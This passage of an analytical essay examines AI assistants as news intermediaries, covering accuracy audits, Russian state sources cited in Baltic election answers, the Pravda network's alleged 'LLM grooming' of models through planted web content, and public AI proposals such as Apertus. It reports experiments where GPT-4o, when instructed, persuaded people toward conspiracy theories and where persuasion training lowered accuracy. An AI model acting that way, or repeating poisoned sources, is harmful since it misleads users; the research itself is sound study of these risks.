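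Each broadcaster graded only about 120 answers to the main questions. Chance alone would have spread their results between roughly 36 and 54 per cent, but they actually ranged from 26 to 67. Some graders were probably stricter than others, and the assistants may also have been worse in some languages. The audit was not designed to separate these explanations.

No one graded human-written summaries by the same rules, either. Short news bulletins also leave out context, and German public television often let politicians' false claims pass unchallenged. The audit therefore cannot show whether people who ask an assistant end up worse informed than they otherwise would be.

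The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of answers with a significant issue in the BBC's results fell from 51 to 37 per cent, which is too large a fall to be chance. The fall in accuracy problems, from 31 to 25 per cent, could be chance, since the rounds covered only 362 and 237 answers. The comparison may understate the improvement because the first round used paid versions of three of the four assistants, or overstate it because the second round had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly.

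### What changed in 2026

The 2026 audits show that the best assistants now answer factual questions about recent news much better than earlier systems did. None of the audits repeats the EBU's method, so they cannot show whether the 45 per cent figure has fallen.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026 on 2,100 questions about the day's reporting by six regional BBC services, including the Russian one. Each question had five possible answers. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6 per cent correctly, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4 per cent and GPT-5 85.0 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash had also written the questions, which may have given it a slight advantage. When the researchers removed the options from one day's questions, average accuracy fell from 87 to about 70 per cent. Questions without options are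 closer to what users experience, although these asked for details that a general reader might not need.

Most of the errors came from search. The chatbot found no relevant page in 39 per cent of them, and in another 33 per cent it found a page on the same subject with different details. Only 3 per cent came from misreading the right page. Better search and better-indexed reporting would therefore remove more errors than a more capable model.

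When Suzgun and colleagues introduced small factual errors into their questions, the chatbots' accuracy dropped to between 19 and 70 per cent. The weakest chatbot accepted the false premise 64 per cent of the time.

A test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, gave a more reassuring result. Its 30 questions contained false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the six chatbots mostly debunked these stories and did better than four search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra monastery, which Russia had shelled. Every chatbot caught the falsehood, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). NPR also took part in the EBU audit,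 so it had no obvious reason to favour the chatbots. The comparison with search engines matters because many people would otherwise use a search engine.

The two results probably differ because journalists and fact-checkers had already written about the propaganda, whereas nobody has debunked a user's small mistake about a story published that morning. However, when the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked AI models about false claims circulating online, several repeated misinformation both before and after it published its checks.

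Assistants are better at summarising an article they already have. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (2026) reports that the source article fully supported 82.8 per cent of the sentences in an average summary and contradicted a fact in only 2.5 per cent. At that rate, about a fifth of ten-sentence summaries would contain a contradiction, which is close to the EBU's figure for inaccurate answers. The two studies' findings may be closer than their headlines suggest.

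Chatbots are still weak on context. Jordaan (2026) concludes in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* that they can get the facts right and still lend some legitimacy to conspiracy theories. One-off audits go out of date quickly, which is a good reason for the recurring benchmark that Full Fact introduced in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*.

### The same question in Latvian, English and Russian

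The best evidence on language comes from Latvia's parliamentary election of 3 October 2026. In *LLM grooming, measured* (2026), a study for NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies put 54 questions to four assistants in three languages over ten weeks. They counted how many of 18,263 answers cited a source that a hostile state owned or influenced. Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) also gives the figures for state-owned sources alone.

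| Language of the question | Cited a state-owned or state-influenced source | Cited a state-owned source |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% | 17.8% |
| English | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Latvian | 4.0% | 1.4% |

The Russian answers relied on such sources more often than the Latvian ones for 52 of the 54 questions. About half of the Russian figure depends on the researchers' judgement of which outlets a hostile state influences. Among these outlets, the assistants most often cited bb.lv, a Russian-language site in Latvia that the researchers think follows Kremlin narratives. It also carries ordinary local news, such as the closure of Latvian Radio 4.

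Factual answers that cited such sources were mostly accurate where the researchers could check them. Claude, for instance, used Russia's Central Election Commission to describe Latvia's electoral system, although Latvian official sources have the same information. The risk is greater on contested subjects. Up to 80 per cent of answers about whether Latvia discriminates against Russian speakers cited these sources. Only 5.4 per cent of the answers that cited the most frequently used hostile state media identified them as such.

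The assistants also differed widely. In Russian, 57.5 per cent of Gemini's answers cited a source of this kind, compared with 41.4 per cent of Claude's, 20 per cent of Google's AI summaries and 16.8 per cent of answers from OpenAI's search. All four could search the same web, so these differences cannot come only from what is available online.

Assistants can also change quickly. In September 2025, Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025) put four questions to five chatbots in Latvian and Russian. Gemini was the only one that cited no Kremlin propaganda outlets, and Grok cited the most, with 25 sources. About a year later, Gemini was the worst of the four assistants in the larger study. The two studies used different questions and different versions of the assistants, and Re:Baltica's test was small, but a recommendation about which assistant to trust may soon be wrong.

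Other studies suggest that the use of Russian matters more on disputed history and politics than on ordinary news. On news from the BBC's Russian service, the chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested were within about two points of their accuracy in English. In Re:Baltica's test, Claude's answer in Russian described the Soviet occupation of the Baltic states as events connected with their "accession" to the USSR, although it added that most of the world considers it an occupation. But no chatbot accepted the claim that fascism was returning to the Baltic states, in either language, even when citing the Russian foreign ministry.

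The research group Policy Genome asked six chatbots seven questions about the war in Ukraine in several languages. According to Euronews (2026), Alice, the assistant of the Russian company Yandex, refused to answer in English. The study's author wrote in the Kyiv Independent that the Chinese model DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian but used Kremlin terms in 29 per cent of its Russian answers. That is probably two of seven answers, so the result is suggestive at most.

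The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages and found that the language had no significant effect, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua. Russian was not among the five. The wording of the question mattered more. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that 11 per cent of answers to neutral questions and 24 per cent of answers to manipulative ones cited sources linked to the Russian state. A person who believes a falsehood and words the question accordingly is therefore more likely to get a source that supports it.

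Not all minority languages have this problem. In a similar study of Sweden's election, which Propastop summarises, 20.9 per cent of answers in Russian cited sources linked to hostile states, compared with less than 1 per cent of answers in Arabic or Somali.

### Thin coverage and state media in training data

An assistant may give a worse answer in one language because its search finds little reliable text in that language. The chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested chose the right answer 79 per cent of the time in Hindi and 89 to 91 per cent in the other languages. One question was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The correct figure, from a BBC Hindi article, was 7 per cent, but the search found English pages that gave 10 to 12 per cent, and the chatbots answered from those. The chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi-language outlet.

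Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, so the number of speakers matters less than how much good reporting the search can find. The same thing can happen in Europe. The Georgian broadcaster in the EBU audit reported that most answers relied on English summaries, even though the journalists had asked for the broadcaster's own material. In Czech, ChatGPT and Copilot both cited a site that Czech military intelligence had identified as a source of Russian disinformation.

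Russian text is plentiful, but much of what covers Baltic politics comes from outlets that Moscow owns or influences. A search about the treatment of Russian speakers in Latvia can therefore return many pages but few by Latvian journalists.

The other explanation is training. A language model learns to predict words partly separately for each language. If most of its Russian training text calls the invasion a "special military operation", the model is likely to use that phrase when someone asks about the war in Russian, and other words when someone asks in English. This can happen without a web search, so blocking sites from search would not prevent it.

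The evidence for this explanation is thinner, because AI companies publish little about their training data and outsiders can rarely examine it. DeepSeek's Russian answers fit it, but they could also come from web search or from how the company adjusted the model after training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developers of one European model tried to reduce the risk. They left out domains under EU sanctions and filtered Russian text by topic, because most Russian-language web content comes from inside Russia, where the law restricts what people can publish. This is a suppression strategy applied before any user asks a question, though the filter may also remove accurate Russian text on the same topics.

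Developers' choices seem to matter. The Institute of the Estonian Language tested 60 models on 75 questions in three languages, covering 14 propaganda narratives. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, Anthropic's Claude models did best, and the French company Mistral's were in the bottom third. A Claude model graded the answers and may have favoured ones that resembled its own, although disinformation experts from Propastop had checked its grading.

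Researchers could compare the two explanations by asking the same questions with search turned on and off. Suzgun and colleagues did this for news events, and accuracy fell from 89–97 per cent with search to 51–61 per cent without it. Search therefore matters most for current affairs. Training probably matters more for older subjects such as the Soviet annexation, because the training data contains a great deal of text about them.

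### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. It published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people seem to read them, so some researchers suspect that the sites are meant for AI systems, which might be trained on the articles or find them in a search. They call this "LLM (large language model) grooming". Tests of how well it works have produced very different results.

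| Test | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims from the network | 33% of answers repeated the claims |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 13 prompts on Kremlin-linked claims, broad and obscure | 5% repeated a claim, 8% cited the network |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, 2026 | 54 questions around the Latvian election | Network was 1% of citations of hostile sources |
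| GDI, October 2026 | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | 70–71% repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites |

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. In the paper's own test, 34 of 416 English answers cited the network. Only four of the 34 used it to support a false claim, and nearly all 34 came from prompts about obscure details. The researchers attribute the problem mostly to data voids, meaning topics that reputable sources barely cover, so a search returns whatever exists. But about a third of the other 30 answers presented the network as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives it more credit than it deserves.

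*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), fits this explanation despite its high figure. GDI deliberately chose topics with a data void, and each of the two models it tested gave 128 answers on contested points. Its 70 per cent is an estimate for topics with a data void, while the 5 per cent comes from a mixture of topics. Neither figure shows how often people ask about topics with a data void, which determines how many falsehoods they encounter.

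The dispute is partly about motive. Motive matters less to users than the disagreement suggests, because an article planted to influence AI has the same effect on the answer as one that simply fills a gap. The network would still become more effective if its operators learned to create data voids, for instance by inventing an event that no journalist has reason to cover.

The network may also matter more in small languages. In the answers that Re:Baltica describes, Grok and Claude cited the network when the question was in Latvian, but cited state outlets such as RIA Novosti and Sputnik directly when it was in Russian. Russian state media publish less in Latvian, so a network that translates automatically could supply Latvian articles that they do not. This is only a hypothesis, since it rests on four questions. In the larger Latvian study, only 4 per cent of the Latvian answers cited any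 hostile source, which is somewhat reassuring.

### An assistant needs something reliable to find

Supplying trusted information and suppressing false information depend on each other more closely in an AI assistant than on television. Suppose a question in Russian about Latvian schools brings up ten pages: three from Latvia's public broadcaster, three from other reliable outlets and four from outlets that follow the Kremlin's line. If the broadcaster's pages disappear, the unreliable share rises from 40 to 57 per cent, even though nobody has published any new propaganda. Latvian Public Media will stop its regular Russian output on 1 January 2027, so there will soon be fewer new pages of this kind.

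Because assistants can translate, reliable reporting in Latvian could in principle serve people who ask in Russian. The Latvian study suggests that assistants often do not use Latvian reporting this way. They cited hostile sources in about a third of Russian answers even though Latvian material was available, and in at least one case a Latvian official site had the same facts. A public broadcaster that stops publishing in Russian would therefore depend on AI companies to make their assistants search across languages.

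Companies can also exclude sources. According to Propastop, Claude almost completely stopped citing Sputnik Latvia and RIA Novosti shortly before the election, possibly because its developer had changed the search or a filter. GDI suggests a regularly updated list of sites to exclude. This form of suppression is easy to carry out, and users who want Sputnik can still visit it where it is not blocked. But in a data void, exclusion leaves the assistant with nothing to cite, and it may guess instead of admitting that it does not know. The assistants in the EBU audit refused only 0.5 per cent of questions.

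Many of the public broadcasters in the EBU audit normally block AI companies from their sites. They lifted the blocks for the audit and restored them afterwards, so everyday answers may draw on less of their reporting than the graded ones did. In the February test, Claude never cited the BBC and GPT-5 almost never did, and both relied on other outlets for the same stories.

Broadcasters have reasons to block AI assistants. Fifteen per cent of the answers that used their material had significant accuracy problems, and 42 per cent of British adults say they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. This would be spillover, because the assistant's mistake would lower acceptance of the broadcaster's accurate reports. Assistants may also keep readers away from the broadcaster's own site. Blocking protects a broadcaster's reputation and traffic, but makes a Russian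 speaker who uses an assistant more likely to get the same news from another source.

None of these audits measured what users believed after reading the answers, and Propastop notes that the Latvian study does not show any influence on the election. Repeating the study's questions during 2027, with matching questions about Estonia, would at least show whether answers in Russian cite more hostile sources once Latvia's public broadcaster has stopped publishing in Russian while Estonia's continues.

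## Proposals for publicly funded AI models and assistants

A commercial assistant may answer a Russian speaker's question about Latvian schools poorly because its model handles Russian badly, its search finds unreliable pages, or the company does not use public reporting. Advocates of public-interest AI have a proposal for each problem. A public body could build a language model, a public broadcaster could run an assistant that searches only its own reporting, or laws and licences could make commercial assistants use public reporting, credit it and show it to readers. All three are ways of supplying trusted information, so the experience of public broadcasters is a good guide to how they might fail.

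### Apertus and other public models

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released the model Apertus in September 2025. According to EPFL AI Center's *Apertus*, they publish its parameters, training code and training data, so anyone can inspect, adapt and run it. Version 1.5 followed in July 2026. "Apertus is not about competing with frontier models from private companies", its technical lead, Imanol Schlag, told CSCS (2026). The team offers it as a foundation for other organisations to build on.

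The table compares it with two other European projects. A GPU hour is one hour of use of one of the chips that train and run such models.

| Model | Public resources | Languages | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Switzerland) | Over 10 million GPU hours and CHF 20 million | More than 1,000 | Version 1.5, free to download |
| GPT-NL (Netherlands) | €13.5 million | Mainly Dutch | Beta, public version expected at the end of the year |
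| OpenEuroLLM (20 European institutions) | Over 10 million GPU hours | Many European languages | Smaller reference models |

The Swiss figures come from the EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative* and cover a whole research programme whose flagship is Apertus. If a GPU hour cost CHF 2 to rent, the computing time would be worth another CHF 20 million, and the total would still be less than the annual income of Estonia's public broadcaster. Spain's ALIA is a similar project covering Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician.

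About 40 per cent of Apertus's training data is in languages other than English, including Romansh and Swiss German. The canton of Ticino uses the model to translate administrative documents. The canton's migration office benefits most, because it handles personal papers in many languages and cannot easily send them to a foreign company. The Basel news site Bajour uses Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have changed their position.

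Few people seem to use Apertus directly. *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that the model passed four million downloads in its first year and that its community lead knows of at least 70 outside deployments. Those downloads average about 330,000 a month, whereas one small version of Meta's Llama had 6 million a month in early 2026. Downloads are also a poor measure of how many people use a model, because one company may download it many times and then serve thousands of people, or nobody. The nonprofit Public AI offers a free chat page, for which it set aside 115,000 GPU hours (*With love, from Switzerland*, Public AI, 2025), enough to run 13 GPUs for a year.

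### How far Apertus lags behind

*Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* (2026), by the digital agency Liip, compares two versions of Liip's chatbot that answers questions using information from the city of Zurich's official website. One version runs on Apertus and the other on GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and cheapest model in its OpenAI family.

| Measure | Apertus 1.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
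|---|---|---|
| Good answers, all users' questions | 59% | 87% |
| Good answers, 25 questions put to both | 76% | 92% |
| Average score on 20 set questions (out of 6) | 4.70 | 5.15 |
| Faithfulness to the city's pages (0 to 1) | 0.56 | 0.84 |

The first row exaggerates the gap between the models, because different people asked each version different questions. In the second row the gap is only four answers, which could be due to chance. Software did the scoring. Liip also gave Apertus half as much source text per question, because it costs about four times as much per unit of text. This handicap is realistic, since a city with a fixed budget would face the same constraint.

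Some of the errors came from the search. The Apertus version scored 6 out of 6 when asked in German how old Zurich is, but 2 when asked in English, probably because its search software struggled to match an English question with German pages. A Russian speaker who queries an Estonian-language archive could have the same problem, however well the model writes Russian. Most errors in the audits of commercial assistants also came from search.

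Apertus 1.5 also refuses more often than version 1.0. When asked who the mayor was, version 1.0 named the previous mayor, while version 1.5 replied that its documents did not contain the name. Liip's measure counts the refusal as an unacceptable answer, but it is an improvement for epistemic security because the user is not given a false belief and knows to look elsewhere.

The other public models are further behind or harder to judge. GPT-NL's developers report that it summarises better than GPT-3, a model from 2020 (Computer Weekly, *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live*, 2026). Tan, Vincent and colleagues call the quality of OpenEuroLLM's models "still unremarkable" (*Position*, 2026). One of these researchers has funding from that project, so they had no reason to understate the models' quality.

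### A broadcaster's own assistant

The EBU's NEO is software that lets audiences ask questions of a broadcaster's archive. Its developers force the model to build each answer from retrieved articles rather than from what it learned in training. NEO first identifies what the user wants, since someone who types "Donald Trump?" may want a biography or today's news. It then searches the archive, grades the articles for relevance and freshness, and answers from the best ones, with links to them. The software switches between models depending on the task, so a broadcaster does not need to build its own.

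Swedish Radio launched its version, Nyhetssök ("News Search"), in February 2025, and it won the Prix Italia for digital innovation that year (EBU, 2025). It answers only from Swedish Radio's own journalism. JournalismAI's *Beyond blue links* reports that Latvia's public broadcaster, LSM, and the Swiss international service Swissinfo have also put versions on their websites. EBU staff built the first prototype in two days. The full system took much longer, but a broadcaster that joins now can share it and avoid most of the cost.

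Neither account gives a budget or the number of users, and I know of no independent audit of NEO's answers. Judging by similar services, use seems to be modest. ChatEurope's *Geopolitics, Defence, and the Economy* reports that its news chatbot received "thousands of questions" from across Europe, mostly from people who wanted to check rumours or get a summary. The two versions of the Zurich chatbot together gave about 30 answers a day in the first half of 2026, in a city of some 450,000 people. Gem, a virtual assistant that nearly 30 Dutch municipalities share, had close to 70,000 conversations in 2024, or about 190 a day.

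An assistant limited to a closed archive won't cite Sputnik, but it also cannot answer questions about anything the broadcaster has not covered. NEO's developers use this limit to find gaps in coverage. When many people ask about a subject missing from the archive, the newsroom learns that there is an audience for reporting it has not done. For a minority-language service, this could be more useful than the answers, because ordinary audience figures count only the people who watched what the broadcaster chose to make.

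Sébastien Noir of the EBU also imagines linking the archives, so that if a Swedish user asks about Oktoberfest and Swedish Radio has nothing, NEO could fetch an article from a German broadcaster. Similarly, a Russian speaker in Latvia could get ERR's Russian-language reporting on the war or the European Union. That reporting would not help her with Latvian pensions, so NEO would have to translate LSM's Latvian articles. The EBU is still researching how to detect translations that change a fact. LSM would also need to know whether an automatic answer in Russian counts as Russian-language content under the law that takes effect in January 2027.

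### Licences and rules for commercial assistants

Most people who use an assistant will probably keep using a commercial one, so the third proposal tries to change what those assistants read and display. The proposal's best-documented licence, however, is for a public model, GPT-NL. In 2025 Dutch news publishers agreed to let GPT-NL train on the archives of more than 30 national and regional titles, according to TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025). TNO, the research organisation that leads the project, expected the deal to double its supply of high-quality Dutch text. The project pays the publishers and publishes the terms. A publisher can leave, but because the team cannot retrain the model on demand, it keeps paying that publisher until the next version comes out.

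This kind of licence does little for people who want the news, because assistants get current news from search, not training data. GPT-NL's developers have also taken technical measures to stop users from extracting the articles, which protects the publishers but means that readers will not see the articles.

A licence for search is closer to what the EBU wants. In January 2025 the French news agency AFP, which receives public money, agreed to let Mistral use AFP stories in its assistant's answers. The stories were in Arabic, English, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish, but not Russian or the Baltic languages. Companies have little commercial reason to pay for reporting aimed at a few hundred thousand people.

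Radiodays Europe reports that the EBU's "Facts In, Facts Out" campaign asks AI companies to use news only with permission, pay for it, show accurate sources and reflect a range of outlets. Companies may ignore these principles. The EBU is also pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on the integrity of information.

Governments could go further and write prominence rules, which require a distributor to make certain services easy to find. Britain's Media Act 2024 does this for public broadcasters' apps on smart televisions. This works on a television because the menu has a first row where the apps can appear. An assistant has no menu, so a regulator would have to decide whether to require that the assistant's search include public reporting, that its answer rely on that reporting, or that the reader see a link to it. The regulator could check what the search includes if it had access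 to the search system, and could check for links by sampling answers. Requiring an assistant to rely on a named source would come close to the state dictating the answer.

Rules that force companies to pay for news could also lead them to drop it. After Canada passed a law in 2023 to make large platforms pay for news, Google negotiated a payment and Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram there. An AI company facing a similar law in Estonia could stop citing Estonian outlets, and its Russian-language answers would then rely on whatever other sources its search found.

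Crediting a source may also make some users less likely to accept an answer. Some Russian speakers in Estonia suspected from the start that ETV+ was counter-propaganda. If an assistant uses ETV+'s report on pensions and names the channel, these users may reject a true answer they would otherwise have accepted. Leaving out the name is not a good solution, because the broadcaster deserves the credit and readers need to be able to check the source. But a more visible link may not always raise acceptance.

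### Funding, access and accountability

Tan and colleagues make the most complete recent argument for public AI. Tan has a stake in public AI because he runs the nonprofit service that offers Apertus to the public. Their argument has three main premises.

The proposals for public funding are based on the premise that good open models will not survive on volunteers and company generosity. Copying ordinary software costs almost nothing, but every answer from a language model uses expensive chips. Companies also learn from their users' questions and corrections, and keep those records to themselves. Apertus's researchers, for example, did not get direct feedback from real-world use until September 2026, when the Swiss company Proton added the model to its assistant Lumo (Anchisi, 2026, *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant*).

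One objection to public funding is that the market already provides capable assistants free of charge. Tan and colleagues reply that companies can withdraw them. Alibaba ended free access to its coding tool Qwen Code in April 2026, and Meta has reportedly decided to release no more open Llama models. This is a fair argument for a public reserve but a weaker one for building it from nothing, since a government could adapt a strong open model and keep a copy that no company can take back. AI Singapore adapts several open models, including Apertus, for Southeast Asian languages. But the developers of most strong open models do not disclose their training data, so the government would inherit whatever slant the data contained.

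One-time funding does not provide a lasting fallback either. Federico Magnolfi, an engineer at a Swiss company that uses Apertus and speaks well of it, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Computer Weekly judges that €13.5 million was not enough for GPT-NL to complement or compete with leading models.

The access premise is that everyone should be able to use competitive AI. In *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) defend it on grounds of fairness. Companies train their models on books, research and web pages that the public produced over generations. Copyright expires and public libraries exist because societies think such knowledge should eventually be open to all. Limiting AI's answers to people who can pay would therefore privatise what the public made.

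This reasoning supports affordable access but does not establish who should provide it. A government could meet the duty by requiring a free version or buying subscriptions for people who cannot afford one. Crowcroft and colleagues also predict that access will shrink as energy and networks run short. Their estimate of 88 billion AI requests a second assumes that 1.47 billion people each send 60 requests a second at once, which is a worst case rather than a forecast. For news, at least, price is not currently the main barrier, because the free versions of the big assistants already answer news questions.

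Proposals based on accountability hold that institutions answerable to the public should run the models. Openness allows some checks that commercial secrecy prevents. For example, researchers could test whether pro-Kremlin wording in Russian-language answers comes from training by searching Apertus's training data for such wording, removing the pages that contain it, retraining a small version and comparing the answers.

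Openness makes faults easier to find but does not remove them. Ibrahim (2025), in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*, reports that Apertus reproduces biases found in commercial systems. The model's openness is also incomplete. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* gave the official summary of the model's training data 54 per cent (grade C) for transparency, noting that the summary mentions web crawlers but not how the developers used them.

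Tan and colleagues also consider the objection that governments could regulate companies instead. They answer that regulation can stop harm but does little to ensure that useful systems exist. Prominence rules are an exception because they require a company to provide something. For news, a rule that changes what a popular assistant reads might achieve more than a separate model that few people use.

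Political control is a more serious worry. Tan and colleagues point to public successes such as GPS, the Hubble telescope and CERN, and argue that a body with many member states is hard to capture. But none of these projects had the job of informing citizens about what their government had done. The Dutch interior ministry leads the testing of GPT-NL and pays for three of the first five pilots, according to Computer Weekly and Digital Government's *GPT-NL preparing for next phase* (2026). That is acceptable for a tool that drafts letters in plain language, but a news assistant under a ministry would lack even the protection that ERR's Council gives the broadcaster. An open model does have one advantage over a broadcaster, because anyone who has downloaded a model such as Apertus can keep running the old version after a government captures it, whereas a government that captures a channel also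 gets its frequencies.

Public AI can also crowd out other work. Apertus takes up a significant share of Switzerland's public computing capacity, and its community lead acknowledges that people disagree about that. Tan and colleagues say that governments could redirect what they already spend on buying AI instead of diverting money from other priorities. That would avoid the trade-off for office software, but not for a culture ministry that must choose between funding a chatbot and funding a newsroom.

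### What a conversation with an AI can change

The best argument for a public assistant is that it might persuade people whom broadcasts do not. Unlike a news bulletin, which gives everyone the same report, an assistant can respond to each person's reasons for believing something.

In an experiment published in *Science* in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. Each person then had a short written conversation with the model GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to argue against that theory using the person's own evidence. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, compared with a control group that talked with the model about something else. The effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true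 and one misleading.

Follow-up experiments by overlapping teams have supported the result and narrowed down the cause. In *Just the Facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand told the model to persuade without using facts and evidence, and the conversations lost their effect. Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations worked about as well when people thought they were talking to a human expert. The effect therefore seems to come from specific, relevant evidence more than from any special authority that people grant to machines. This is encouraging for broadcasters too, since an editor who knows which arguments viewers find convincing can answer them on air.

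The same technique can mislead. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, recruited about 2,700 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told GPT-4o to argue either for it or against it. The model raised belief in the theory about as effectively as it lowered it. The standard version, with OpenAI's safeguards, raised belief nearly as much as a version without them. Participants also rated the model more favourably when it argued for the theory. A second, corrective conversation reversed the new beliefs, and instructing the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to mislead.

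Making a model more persuasive can also make it less accurate, even when nobody asks for falsehoods. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. The training methods and instructions that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, apparently because the models persuaded people by making more factual claims, some of them false. A public assistant could become less accurate in the same way if its operators judged it by how many minds it changed.

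These experiments paid people to take part, so they are also subject to the demand problem. The hypothetical audience gets news that is 40 per cent propaganda and accepts half of that propaganda. If a conversation cut the share a person accepts from 50 to 40 per cent, that person's information score would rise by 4 points. If one person in ten had such a conversation, the average score would rise by 0.4 points. Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes that a conversation about one falsehood lowers belief in all the others.

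### Five conditions from broadcasting

Public broadcasters succeeded where people used and trusted them, and where they were independent of the government, worked in the audience's language and reported well. The table applies these conditions to the three proposals.

| Condition | Public model | Broadcaster's assistant | Rules for commercial assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use it | Mostly inside other products | Probably few | Yes, already |
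| People trust it | Unknown | Probably as much as the broadcaster | Mixed |
| Independent of government | Depends on who runs it | As independent as the broadcaster | Depends on who chooses the favoured outlets |
| Works in their language | Best case for small languages | Only with translation or reporting in that language | Yes for Russian, less so for small languages |
| Content is good | Needs someone else's reporting | Good where the archive is | Good if the search finds it |

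Rules for commercial assistants would reach more users than the other proposals, but this advantage is limited. In a 2025 survey, 9 per cent of American adults said they got news from AI chatbots often or sometimes (Pew Research Center, 2026). Only 24 per cent of those who got news from chatbots at all found it easy to tell what was true. These users may well welcome a link to a source they know.

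People have the most reason to trust a broadcaster's assistant where the broadcaster has already earned their trust. In Sweden, 72 per cent of people aged 18 to 84 think that Swedish Radio is worth what they pay for it, according to Sveriges Radio. Estonia's Russian speakers trust ERR less than Estonian speakers do, so an assistant under ERR's name would start at the same disadvantage with them as ETV+. It would mostly attract people who already follow the channel, and a favourable comparison between its users and other people would be a selection effect.

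The rules are weakest on independence, because someone has to decide which outlets an assistant must favour. In Poland in 2022, a rule favouring public broadcasters would have sent users to the captured broadcaster TVP. Criteria that any outlet can meet, such as publishing corrections and disclosing owners, would be safer than a list of names, though a captured broadcaster could meet some of them too.

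The minority audiences have different needs depending on their language. Companies have little reason to make their models good at Romansh, and a public model such as Apertus may be the only one whose developers try. Russian is widely spoken, and commercial models already write it well. Russian speakers in the Baltic states lack reliable reporting in Russian about the country they live in, which a new model does not provide.

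### Where an assistant differs from a broadcaster

The five conditions apply well to AI assistants because an assistant, like a broadcast channel, helps only people who use and believe it. But assistants have three features with no close equivalent in broadcasting, and these change what a public body would have to do.

A pensioner in Narva can ask an assistant about her own case at midnight and ask again if she does not understand the answer, which a news bulletin does not allow. But a bulletin tells people about things they did not know to ask about. Someone who never asks whether parliament has changed the language law will not learn of it from an assistant, and someone who asks why Ukraine shelled a monastery is already assuming the false claim that it did.

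An assistant's errors also differ between users. When a broadcaster makes a mistake, everyone watching sees the same one, a regulator can replay the recording, and the editor can correct it the next evening. If an assistant gives the wrong answer to one person in a hundred, an auditor would have to ask the same question about 300 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the error at least once, and repeat the test in each language. Nobody can send a correction to the people who received the wrong answer unless the operator keeps a record of their conversations, which many of them would reasonably dislike. Marchal and colleagues include falsifiability among the properties that would justify trust in such systems. For a news answer, that means at least a working link to a page that supports it.

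Finally, one model may serve everyone. This makes the idea affordable for small audiences, because the same system can answer in Estonian, Russian and Ukrainian, but it also removes a protection that people get from having several newsrooms. If two newspapers each get a fact wrong 5 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a reader who checks both will find both wrong in one case in 400. If both newspapers repeat the mistakes of a single model that is wrong equally often, that could rise to one case in 20.

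A public news assistant would also be faster to capture than a broadcaster. Poland's government had to replace managers and journalists to change TVP, and viewers could see the difference. The experiments with conspiracy theories suggest that changing an assistant may take only a new instruction, which users never see. A public assistant would therefore need stronger safeguards. For example, its operator could publish its instructions and the list of sources it searches, and let outsiders test it without permission.

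### The same money spent on reporting

Governments that worry about minority-language audiences could pay for more journalism instead. Estonia launched ETV+ with an extra €2.53 million in ERR's 2015 budget, so GPT-NL's €13.5 million would have covered that sum for more than five years. If a Russian-speaking reporter costs €50,000 a year, the same money would employ 27 reporters for ten years. At three articles a week for 45 weeks a year, they would publish about 36,000 articles. The salary and the pace are assumptions, and the calculation leaves out the cost of editors and studios.

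Reporting has the advantage that many products can use it. A reader can find an article on ERR's Russian site, a radio presenter can read it out, and any assistant with access can draw on it. Suppose that 10 per cent of Estonia's roughly 300,000 Russian speakers get news from an AI assistant each week, matching the international average in the Reuters Institute's survey. If a new public assistant attracted one in twenty of them, it would reach 1,500 people. Better Russian-language reporting could improve the answers that all 30,000 get. The public assistant would have to help each of its users twenty times as much to do the same good.

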